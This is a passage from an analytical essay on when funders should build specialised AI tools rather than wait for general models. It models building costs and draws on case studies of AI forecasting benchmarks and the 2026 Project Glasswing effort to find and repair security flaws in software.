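Open models mainly lower running costs. In September, according to Mozilla, the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on another general index at 60% of the price. Open models also give teams a better starting point for fine-tuning, which can lower the cost of building. A court that can't send its records to an AI company has to wait three to six months for an open model as good as today's best closed one. Its toolmakers can start now by designing the aid on a closed model with invented disputes, then switch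 to the open one later.

### The cost of building

The cost of building is harder to track, because nobody sells a standard negotiation aid at a posted price. Building time gives a rough idea. Cat Wu says that at Anthropic the time from idea to product fell from 6–12 months to perhaps a week. If that drop took two years, building time halved every four or five months.

This is probably too fast for most tools, because an outside team also has to collect data, test the product and win users. Builders can also misjudge how much AI speeds them up, as the 2025 trial with programmers showed. Testing may get more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the overall cost of running benchmarks had stayed level or risen, and that testing some models on a set of software problems now costs thousands of dollars. The calculations below assume, as a guess, that the cost of building a whole tool halves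 every 12 months.

### When waiting finishes a job sooner

Waiting can save time as well as money. In 1999 a group of astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when it does, in a half-serious paper that they said took two days to write. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore’s Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, imagine a researcher with a fixed budget who will buy one computer and run one long calculation on it. The computing power that the budget buys doubles every *D* months, and the calculation would take *W* months on a computer bought today. If the researcher waits *s* months before buying, it finishes after

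*s* + *W* × 2^(−*s*/*D*) months.

At the start, each month of waiting shortens the calculation by about *W* × ln 2 ÷ *D* months. Waiting helps only if this saving is more than one month, so *W* must be greater than *D* ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44*D*.

Gottbrath and colleagues took *D* to be 18 months, which gives a threshold of 26 months. For a calculation of 41.2 months, the best plan is to wait a year, buy a computer, and run it for 26 months. This finishes more than three months sooner than starting immediately. The researchers found it reassuring that a threshold exists, because without one it would always be better to wait and no work would get done.

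In the podcast episode *Why Your AI Product Will Be Obsolete in Six Months*, Stancil, Bowne-Anderson and Gilchrist discuss whether this is a terrible time to start a company. Stancil argues that a team that starts in six months will avoid much of today's awkward engineering, and that starting in a year would be better still. Taken literally, this is a reason never to start, but each further year of waiting saves less. If the cost of a $1.2 million tool halves every year, waiting saves $600,000 in the first year, $300,000 in the second and $150,000 in the third.

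A software team can also upgrade its tools partway through a project, an option the astronomers ruled out. Suppose a project would take 36 months with today's AI coding tools, and improvements in those tools double the team's pace every 12 months. A team that starts now and keeps the same tools finishes in month 36. If it waits for the best moment to start and then keeps the tools available at that point, it finishes in month 30. If it starts now and adopts each improvement as it appears, it finishes after about 19 and a half months. A team that keeps upgrading always finishes earlier by starting earlier, so its only reason to wait is to save money.

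### Adding the value of having the tool

The astronomers' calculation gives no value to having results early, which is the whole purpose of a head start. Suppose a tool costs *C* to build now and this cost halves every *D* months. Once built, the tool gives its users a benefit of *v* a month, after running costs, until general models make it redundant in month *T*. Building it after *s* months gives a net benefit of

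*v* × (*T* − *s*) − *C* × 2^(−*s*/*D*).

Waiting the first month loses *v* and saves about *C* × ln 2 ÷ *D*, and each later month saves less. So if *v* is at least *C* × ln 2 ÷ *D*, building now is better than any delay. Building now is worthwhile only if the total benefit, *v* × *T*, is also greater than *C*.

If *v* is below the threshold, the best delay is

(*D* ÷ ln 2) × ln(*C* × ln 2 ÷ (*v* × *D*)) months.

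By then the cost has fallen to *v* × *D* ÷ ln 2, which equals the value the tool provides in 1.44*D* months. This is the same threshold as the astronomers', with money in place of computing time. Waiting is worthwhile only if the tool will then last longer than 1.44*D* months, because otherwise it never repays its cost.

For a tool that costs $1.2 million and whose cost halves every 12 months, the threshold is about $69,000 a month. The table gives the net benefit in four invented cases.

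| Benefit a month | Redundant in month | Build now | Wait 6 months | Wait 12 months | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 36 | $2.40m | $2.15m | $1.80m | Build now |
| $50,000 | 36 | $0.60m | $0.65m | $0.60m | Wait about 5.7 months |
| $100,000 | 9 | −$0.30m | −$0.55m | Too late | Do not build |
| $20,000 | 48 | −$0.24m | −$0.01m | $0.12m | Wait about 21.5 months |

In the $50,000 case, waiting for the best moment gains only about $52,000 over building now, and waiting a full year comes out exactly even. For a team in this position, the date matters much less than whether the tool is really worth $50,000 a month.

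The third tool is as useful as the first while it lasts, but it doesn't last long enough to recover its cost. Waiting makes this worse, because each month of delay loses $100,000 of benefit and saves less than $69,000. The tool would have to be cheaper to be worth building. A boost of 5 points on Epoch's index lasts about 4.3 months at the recent pace of progress, so at $100,000 a month it is worth at most $430,000.

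The last tool would lose money if the team built it today, but it would be worth building in about 21 months. People who say "wait for the next model" are most clearly right in this case. The tool is modest, nothing is about to replace it, and nobody suffers much without it.

Funders who worry about catastrophes have a reason to build early when they don't know the date of the danger and it could come soon, even if their tools don't provide a steady monthly benefit. Suppose a negotiation aid would be worth $6 million if it were ready when a critical period began, and the period is equally likely to begin in any of the next 60 months. Each month of delay then gives up a one in 60 chance of $6 million, which is worth $100,000. If the funder knew that nothing would happen for two years, the aid would have no value until then, and the funder could wait and build it for $300,000.

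### What moves the threshold

Only costs that fall count towards the threshold. If half of the $1.2 million pays for mediators' time and a trial in a court, and those costs stay the same, waiting saves half as much and the threshold drops to about $35,000 a month. The $50,000 tool is then worth building now. The case for waiting gets weaker as more of a project's cost goes to things AI can't make cheaper.

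The formula treats building as instantaneous, but the threshold is the same for a slow project if the team pays its costs monthly and keeps upgrading its tools. Suppose the $1.2 million covers 12 months of work at today's pace. With upgrades, the team finishes in about 9 months and spends about $912,000. Starting a month later would delay the launch by 0.59 months and save 0.41 months of costs. At $100,000 per month of work, that saving is $41,000, which equals the benefit lost to the delay if the tool is worth $69,000 a month, the same threshold as before. A team that had to keep the tools it started with would need a benefit of about $226,000 a month to justify starting now, because waiting could give it much faster tools for the whole project. The tool must still launch early enough to repay its cost.

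Falling running costs justify a delay only when the tool is too expensive to run at first, because a tool built today can move to cheaper models later. Suppose the negotiation aid gives users $100,000 of benefit a month but costs $60,000 a month to run. The net benefit of $40,000 is below the threshold, so the team should wait. The best delay is about two months if running costs fall at the rate Roodman and Bye report, and about five months at Zhu's much slower rate. Although these rates differ widely, they change the best delay by only about three months.

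If AI progress doubled in speed, building costs would halve every 6 months instead of 12, and general models would make the tool redundant in month 18 instead of month 36. The threshold for building immediately would rise to about $139,000 a month. It would then be best to wait about 2.8 months before building the tool worth $100,000 a month, and its net benefit would fall from $2.4 million to $0.65 million. Doubling the pace has the same effect on this decision as halving the tool's monthly benefit. But for a protective tool, each month may be worth more when progress is that fast.

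### The same choice with computer chips

Chip buyers have faced this choice for decades. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth model a buyer who can use general processors, which improve every year, or pay for a specialised chip that does one job faster. The specialised chip is expensive to design, so it pays off only if buyers need enough copies to spread that cost and its lead over general processors is large enough. Few jobs met both conditions when general processors were improving quickly, but many more did as that progress slowed.

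How long a head start lasts depends heavily on how fast the general technology improves. A chip that is ten times as fast as general processors keeps its lead for 5.7 years if they improve by 50% a year, and for about 24 years if they improve by 10%. If the effective computation behind general AI models grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier illustration of catch-up times, an AI technique worth a tenfold increase keeps its lead for one year.

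The comparison with chips is therefore discouraging for specialised AI tools while general models keep improving quickly, but it suggests that many more would be worth building if progress slowed. It fits fine-tuned models best, because redoing the fine-tuning for each new general model is much like redesigning a chip. It is too pessimistic about scaffolding that is easy to move to a new model. Software also gets cheaper to build over time, whereas the chip comparison is mainly about whether to pay a large fixed cost at all.

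The number of users matters in both cases. At the $69,000 threshold, a negotiation aid that handles 100 disputes a month has to be worth about $690 to the people in each dispute. If it handles 10,000 a month, it only has to be worth about $7. So a small charity may be right to wait for general models while a national court service is right to build now.

### What to do while waiting

The most useful thing to build early may be a rough version of the tool. Stancil and colleagues point out that a working app is an excellent specification even if its code is a mess, because a later model could rebuild it cleanly. A week-long prototype also shows whether anyone wants the tool, which improves the estimate of *v*. In the $50,000 case, learning that the tool is really worth $20,000 a month would stop the team from building something that loses money over its 36 months, and that would save much more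 than the team could gain by choosing a better start date.

A team shouldn't wait for cheaper software before starting work that depends on outside schedules, such as getting a court to approve a trial. If it expects to build in six months, it can seek approval now and may have it by then. It would lose little if it later dropped the project.

A waiting team should also decide in advance what would make it start. In the $50,000 case, it should start when the cost of building falls to about $866,000. After each major model release, when prices tend to drop, the team could get a new estimate and rerun its practice disputes on the plain model. It also needs to notice if the tool becomes more urgent. If two governments that might use the tool enter a dispute, and its value rises from $50,000 to $100,000 a month, the team should start at once, even though the software will be cheaper next year.

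## Would others have built it anyway? The case of AI forecasting

A team that builds a tool at the right time may still achieve nothing if someone else was about to build it. In Forethought's appendices, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe two ways the market could offset the effect of a funder's investment. Companies may already be building the tool, because good opportunities attract people seeking profit. Or companies may cut back their own work in response to the funding, because competing with a subsidised tool is less profitable.

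Suppose companies would employ ten engineers on negotiation aids without a grant. A funder pays for four more for two years, and the companies respond by moving three of their own to other products, so the field gains only one engineer. If the companies take a year to respond, the field has four extra engineers in the first year and one in the second. But if they also take a year to move their engineers back after the grant ends, the field is three engineers short in the third year. With or without the delays, the funder pays for eight engineer-years of work and the field gains two. The delays only move the work earlier, which may be all the funder wants if people need the tool soon.

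Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt rely partly on this delay, which they think could last a year or two. They also suggest choosing tools that earn little on the market. A tool that helps two governments avoid a war, for example, has few buyers, and most of the people it protects will never pay for it. A funder can also show that a tool works, which may lead companies to add engineers instead of removing them.

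AI forecasting is a good test of this argument. Finnveden recommended early work on it in the August 2024 essay for Forethought, before anyone knew how the field would develop. Forecasts are also easy to score once the outcome is known.

### Halawi and colleagues' system

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system to answer yes-or-no questions from forecasting websites. A language model broke each question into smaller ones, searched news services, discarded irrelevant articles and summarised the 15 best. GPT-4 then followed written instructions to restate the question, argue for each outcome, weigh the arguments and check for overconfidence.

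The team also fine-tuned a second version of GPT-4. They generated about 74,000 practice forecasts on old questions, kept about 13,000 that beat the human crowd without straying far from it, and trained the model on 6,000 of those. The final forecast was an average of three forecasts from each version of GPT-4, with the extremes trimmed.

The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The table gives average scores on 914 questions posted after the models' training data ended.

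| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| GPT-4 with a plain prompt | 0.208 |
| The system without news or fine-tuning | 0.206 |
| The system with news but no fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| The full system | 0.179 |
| The human crowd | 0.149 |

The full system closed about half the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd. It favoured the right outcome 71.5% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the crowd. News search accounted for about two thirds of the improvement, fine-tuning for most of the rest, and the reasoning routine for almost nothing.

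Six months later, *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024) reported human-level results from a small group of AI agents without fine-tuning. But like Halawi and colleagues, its researchers tested their system on questions that were already settled. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting website that has reviewed the field, distrusts claims of human-level accuracy from such tests because the system can see the answer, for example in an article that was updated after its listed date. A safer test uses questions that nobody can answer yet.

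### Two years of live scores

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A program uses public databases to generate the others, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The program checks outcomes every night and updates a public ranking. In 2024 the best models did about as well as members of the public, and significantly worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

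As of October 2025, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute, which runs ForecastBench, projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 the median superforecaster on an expert panel expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028.

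AI matched superforecasters sooner than either date, at least by the Forecasting Research Institute's reading. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that entries from the start-up Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing new systems with a human score based on forecasts last collected in 2024.

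*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raised a different problem. On market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price. By August, 442 of its 527 entrants had done worse than that price, and none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. An AI forecaster that only matches the market adds little where a market exists, but it could still be very useful for the many policy questions on which nobody is trading.

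Metaculus's tournaments avoid relying on an old human score, because each time ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, which can't see their forecasts. Metaculus then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

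Metaculus also enters its own plain bots. Each runs one model with a news search and a prompt of about 30 lines, and combines five forecasts. The table uses Metaculus's figures up to spring 2026 and the summer result from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals | Place of a leading plain bot |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 4th |
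| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 6th |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 1st |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 2nd of 96 |
| Autumn 2025 | | 14th of 134 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | 18th of 173 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | |

The bots made no clear progress against the professionals for a year, then almost caught up. Neither of the last two differences between them is statistically significant. Individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, but in the spring nine of ten had beaten every bot or come close.

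### When engineering began to pay

The last column is evidence against the idea that better models make engineering pointless. In the first year, a short prompt on the newest model beat almost everything other developers had built. The best plain bot then dropped from the top 2% of the field to about the top 10%, and stayed there in the spring. Metaculus thinks models have become much better at using forecasting scaffolds.

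The drop is also partly due to developers being able to switch to a newer model during the tournament, when Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. In the spring, nine of the ten highest-ranked developers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4, while the best plain bot used GPT-5.1.

In a large tournament in autumn 2025, the five best engineered bots scored 5 to 11 points more per question than a plain baseline. Plain bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so they would need roughly 6 to 12 months to catch up. Metaculus summarises this lead as nine months of model progress. That is probably too high for a typical engineered bot, because the winners of a large tournament are likely to have been lucky as well as good. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general models about six months behind specialised forecasters.

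It is much less clear what the best developers do differently. In the autumn survey, winners who limited how extreme their forecasts could be tended to score higher than other winners, with a correlation of 0.48. In the spring, the correlation across all the bots was −0.03. Metaculus tested 33 features of the spring bots, and none had a statistically significant link with accuracy after correcting for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4 had the strongest link, followed by checking similar questions or markets and reading web pages directly.

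Researching the question seems to matter more than clever reasoning, as it did for Halawi and colleagues. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on another engineered system, calls search arguably the most critical component. But a team can set up good search quickly. Some of the ten best bots in autumn 2025 took less than 40 hours to build, and hobbyists made seven of the ten best in spring 2026.

Someone who put off engineering a forecasting bot in 2024 would have lost little accuracy. Plain bots ranked near the top for the next year, and by the time engineering gave bots an advantage, a hobbyist could do it with a week of work. A funder who paid for scaffolding in 2024 would have gained early experience more than a lasting lead.

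### Finnveden's expectations

Finnveden's prediction that hard-coded steps would disappear has only partly come true. The leading systems increasingly let the model decide what to search for next, and Metaculus found strong evidence that this works better than a single search. Yet Cassi's system, the best on ForecastBench in July 2026, still follows a sequence close to the one Halawi and colleagues used in 2024. It generates sub-questions, retrieves and filters articles, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them.

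Cassi's success shows that a fixed sequence can remain competitive for more than two years if its builders keep replacing the models inside it. A funder who rejected every such design in 2024 would have rejected what became one of the best systems of 2026. This doesn't prove Finnveden wrong, because he was describing the systems people will use when AI transforms society, and he gave no date for that.

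Finnveden had worried that the models of 2024 might be too weak to write and resolve questions automatically, but within weeks ForecastBench avoided this problem by using templates and databases, which need little intelligence. Automatic questions have lasted, and Metaculus now uses them in MiniBench, a smaller contest that runs every two weeks. In Metaculus's autumn survey, 54% of participants said MiniBench was useful for improving their bots. But people still write the questions for the main tournament, which need precise wording and subjects worth asking about.

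The larger hope was that companies could train better forecasters on huge numbers of automatically generated questions. Results have been modest. Mantic, a forecasting start-up, fine-tuned an open model until it matched Gemini 3 Pro on past questions, but Metaculus knew of no fine-tuned open model that had beaten the best general models. People outside the AI companies can't easily try the same training on the best closed models.

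Forecasting benchmarks have lasted longer, as Finnveden expected, only while someone has paid to renew them. Halawi and colleagues' test questions went out of date within seven months, because the newest models by then had training data from after the events and might have seen the answers. ForecastBench is still in use after two years because its maintainers keep adding questions about the future. Its human scores still aged, and the institute planned to recruit superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

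One of his proposals has largely not been carried out. He wanted models trained only on data from before a chosen date, so that researchers could test long-range forecasting on later events that weren't in the training data. In 2026, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* still recommended this kind of data infrastructure as perhaps the most useful near-term investment in forecasting, and said there was probably already enough interest in investing in the tools themselves.

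### Who paid, and who uses the forecasts

Universities and philanthropic funders supported much of the early public work. Halawi and colleagues were at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded FutureSearch's tests and later helped pay for Metaculus's review of the field. Metaculus's *FutureEval* (2026) offers developers $175,000 a year in prizes, a small sum compared with what AI companies spend on their models.

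By 2026 companies were doing more of the work of building AI forecasters. FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen sell forecasts, and xAI and Google DeepMind enter ForecastBench. Some start-ups also trade on their own predictions. One founder told Alexander (2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*) that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The story is unchecked and the founder has a product to promote, but even the possibility of such profits explains why investors became interested without a charity's encouragement.

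There is no sign that philanthropy drove companies away. The number of bots in Metaculus's main tournament rose from 96 in mid-2025 to 274 in summer 2026. The total includes Metaculus's own bots, and it might have risen further without the funding, but it seems unlikely that many companies withdrew.

Some of the public work is still useful to people who had no part in it. ForecastBench publishes forecasts and reasoning that others can use for training. Metaculus reported that the bot that won its mid-2025 tournament was open-source, so other developers can copy it and build on it.

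Adoption by decision-makers has been slower. Finnveden thought AI forecasts would catch on more easily than human ones, partly because people in AI are used to measuring performance with numbers. Their lower cost should help too. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters charges thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas the 15 best bots in autumn 2025 spent about $1.40 a question. Yet in May 2026 Metaculus concluded that fitting forecasts into products people use had replaced accuracy as the main obstacle, and that nobody yet knew which products would succeed.

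AI forecasts have some users outside finance. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, publishes them alongside experts' forecasts (*July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, 2026). This informs debate, which is easier than changing decisions. Alexander says it is hard to convince politicians to take forecasts seriously, but expects AI safety funders to be more receptive.

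Unfortunately, those funders most want forecasts of AI progress, which forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. One miss proves little, but Alexander cites many similar ones.

### The world without the early work

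Nobody can observe how AI forecasting would have developed without its early supporters. They may have made no difference to accuracy, because general models improved for other reasons and traders had plenty of incentive to make the remaining improvements. Or public rankings and prizes may have drawn in the developers who now lead the field. The record fits both explanations, because we would expect rising scores and a growing number of companies in either case.

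The details suggest that early work had a small effect on the tools and a larger one on public evidence about them. A start-up that trades on its forecasts learns how good they are from its profits, so it would have had a private test anyway. But it has little reason to pay professionals to compete against its rivals' bots, or to publish the results when it loses. Without Metaculus and ForecastBench, a government choosing a forecasting service might have had to rely only on the companies' own claims.

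The same pattern is appearing with conditional forecasts, which say how likely one event is if another happens. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer them, although the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now preparing a better test, which uses a strategy game modelled on *Civilization* to study cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

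Forecasting is also unusually well suited to commercial development. Results come quickly, anyone can score the forecasts, and accurate ones can make money. A company has much less to gain from a tool that helps governments reach agreements or warns of a rare disaster. Early funding could therefore make a large difference to those tools even if it made little difference to forecasting software.

Before making a grant, a funder can at least record when it expects someone else to build the tool if the grant isn't made. It could ask an AI forecaster for that date, but conditional questions and questions about AI progress are among the areas where AI forecasters are weakest, and this question is of both kinds. If they still underestimate how fast AI develops, they will put the date too late, and the grant will look more useful than it is.

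## Can a few months change the outcome? Software defence in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, the mistakes in software that let attackers break in. Anthropic wanted them to fix as many flaws as possible before attackers had a similar model. Public records show much of what the defenders did with this head start, so the case can test whether a lead of a few months has a lasting effect.

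### The AI Cyber Challenge

Specialised tools for this job came first. From 2023 to 2025 the American defence agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, calls the largest competition to date for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The entries relied heavily on general models. According to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical support and $350,000 in credits.

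For the final, in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. DARPA says the teams found 54 and repaired 43, in an average of 45 minutes and at a cost of about $152 per successful task. DARPA's announcement gives rates of 86% and 68% for the final, which would fit a total of 63 planted flaws instead of 70. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% and repaired 25%.

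The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and repaired 11. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 repairs were to Java programs. The teams repaired none of the six flaws they found in C, an older language that much of the internet's basic software still uses.

DARPA released four of the seven finalists' systems immediately and planned to release the rest within weeks. It then offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonus prizes for using their systems on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found 83 flaws by March 2026.

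General models improved greatly over the same period. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. By May 2026 Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had flagged 6,202 apparently serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outside security firms had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real.

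That is about 19 times what the finalists found, but Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in credits, about 70 times the bonus prizes. We therefore can't tell from the totals how much a finalist's system would still add to a 2026 model, but they do show that by 2026 a defender with access to the best general model could find far more flaws than anyone had time to repair.

### Project Glasswing

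Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It restricted Mythos Preview to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and to roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software, Fortune (2026) reported. In June it added about 150 others, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In the launch statement, Anthropic said it was hurrying because it expected that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who would misuse them.

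The partners were to scan and repair their own software. For open-source software, Anthropic did the scanning and passed possible flaws to six outside security firms. The firms tried to reproduce each one, judged how serious it was, and wrote a report for the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, often as volunteers. The maintainers then had to write and release a repair, and users had to install it.

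Anthropic created this lead by restricting access to a general model, which almost no funder could do. Funders can therefore learn little from Glasswing about how to get a lead, but they can learn a lot about how to use one.

### When the lead ran out

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. With a lag of four to seven months from 7 April, attackers could have expected a freely downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November.

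Mythos Preview may have been further ahead than a typical closed model, in which case the lead lasted longer. But some attackers didn't have to wait for an equally capable model. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that open models had already made restricting access pointless. A somewhat weaker model can still find flaws that defenders have neglected for years, and some attackers bought illicit access to closed models.

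### What defenders repaired

Anthropic last updated its public figures on 2 November, almost seven months after the launch, so they are close to a final account of what the lead achieved in open-source software. The early counts in the table come from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a company that sells data on security flaws. The latest counts come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

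| | Late May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | | 5,087 |
| Repaired, on Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in Anthropic's ledger | | 202 | 217 |

The main dispute is over the last two rows. VulnCheck used the ledger, Anthropic's list of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count as 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so maintainers had fixed only about 4%. VulnCheck also noted that the ledger had gained just 15 fixes since September.

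Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these figures against the dashboard, which counts every reported flaw that maintainers have released a repair for, whether or not they replied to the report. It listed 629 repaired flaws, about 12% of those reported, including 208 repaired after the September count. The dashboard is the better measure of how many repairs exist. VulnCheck had itself noticed the discrepancy in September, and it is fair to blame Anthropic for publishing two such different numbers.

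In its May update, Anthropic gave other explanations for the low count: many flaws were still within the 90 days it normally gives maintainers before publishing details, some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and some had asked it to slow down. By November, the 90-day period was a weaker explanation for flaws reported in the spring, but more than two thirds of the reports went out after May.

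The biggest omission from Anthropic's figures is flaws in the partners' own software. Cornelißen points out that when a company like Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly repairs a flaw in its own product, the figures don't include it. Some partners did speed up their repairs. By May, a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many repairs as usual, according to Anthropic.

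Microsoft repaired nearly 1,000 flaws in September, about ten times its normal monthly number, and more than 1,400 in October. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, reports that its total for the year had passed 4,000. The previous record was 1,261, in 2020. Microsoft credits language models in general for finding so many, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview. Still, in one month the company repaired over twice as many flaws as open-source maintainers had repaired from Anthropic's reports in seven months. Microsoft controls its own code and can pay people to repair it, whereas Anthropic had to send its findings to volunteers at 680 separate projects.

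### Why repair was slower than discovery

Much of the delay came before maintainers heard about the flaws. By November the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. They confirmed 6,009 of these as real, but Anthropic's dashboard shows 1,862 reports reaching maintainers by that route. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it hasn't had the capacity to report many of the flaws it has confirmed.

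In October Anthropic opened a scanning service that maintainers can ask to join, and it sent unchecked findings in bulk to those who wanted them. That moved the checking from Anthropic's contractors to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 by early November. He judged that 19 weren't security flaws and the other six were minor.

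This can be true even though Anthropic counts 94.2% of reviewed findings as real. That rate covers only findings that the outside firms checked, and it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so a finding counted as real can still waste a maintainer's time. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that some totals fell in November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of one another.

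Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning project that checks every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have repaired 96 of them (80%). Cornelißen has an obvious interest in the comparison, and 96 repairs is far fewer than 629. But the comparison suggests that Anthropic could have got more repairs from each hour of maintainers' scarce time by sending fewer, better reports.

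AI could in principle write the repairs too, and the contest finalists repaired 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports much worse results for ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six real flaws. The models seldom closed every way of exploiting a flaw without changing how the program behaved. Sometimes their repairs passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, so maintainers can't accept a model's repair without checking it. The researchers chose complex, high-impact flaws, which made the test hard, and newer models may do better.

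Even a good repair has no effect until users install it. Krebs notes that companies often have to test updates first, in case they break other software, and that Microsoft's huge releases are putting extra strain on the people who test them. Publishing a repair can also reveal the flaw to attackers, and Epoch AI warned on 29 October that AI had made it easier to exploit such flaws before the update reaches users. Anthropic's count of 629 overstates how many flaws had become harmless because it includes repairs that many users haven't installed.

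### What attackers did

Defenders saw little change in attacks for most of the lead. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that in early November British officials still hadn't seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws, though they expected more incidents.

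Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. September is five months after Glasswing began, which is within the range expected from the measured lags. The timing may be a coincidence, because attackers also needed the hacking software.

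The agency added that none of the weaknesses behind these attacks were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Many of the victims had not fixed weaknesses they already knew how to fix. A better model for finding unknown software flaws would have helped them little, however long only defenders had access to it.

Attackers also seem to use only a tiny share of the flaws that people find. Krebs reports that by mid-October 2026, Microsoft had repaired more than 4,000 flaws that year, while the American government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of those known to be exploited. That is roughly 0.6%, though the list can't include exploitation that nobody has noticed.

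Attackers have exploited two (about 0.5%) of the 442 recorded flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the share would also be low if Glasswing is working, because maintainers would have repaired the flaws first.

### How much the lead achieved

The case for Glasswing is that repairs outlast the partners' head start in finding flaws. That head start ends when an open model matches Mythos Preview, but the 629 repairs remain, along with whatever changes the partners made to their own products.

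If attackers would have exploited the same share of the 629 flaws as of Microsoft's, about 0.6%, the repairs prevented roughly four from being exploited. The true figure could be higher, because Anthropic gave priority to serious flaws and attackers are most dangerous when no repair exists. It could also be lower, because other people would have repaired some of the flaws anyway. VulnCheck found cases in which a repair came out before Anthropic had reported the flaw, including one in the encryption software OpenSSL that another group, AISLE, had already found and fixed. Preventing even four could matter, because a single exploited flaw in widely used software can affect thousands of organisations.

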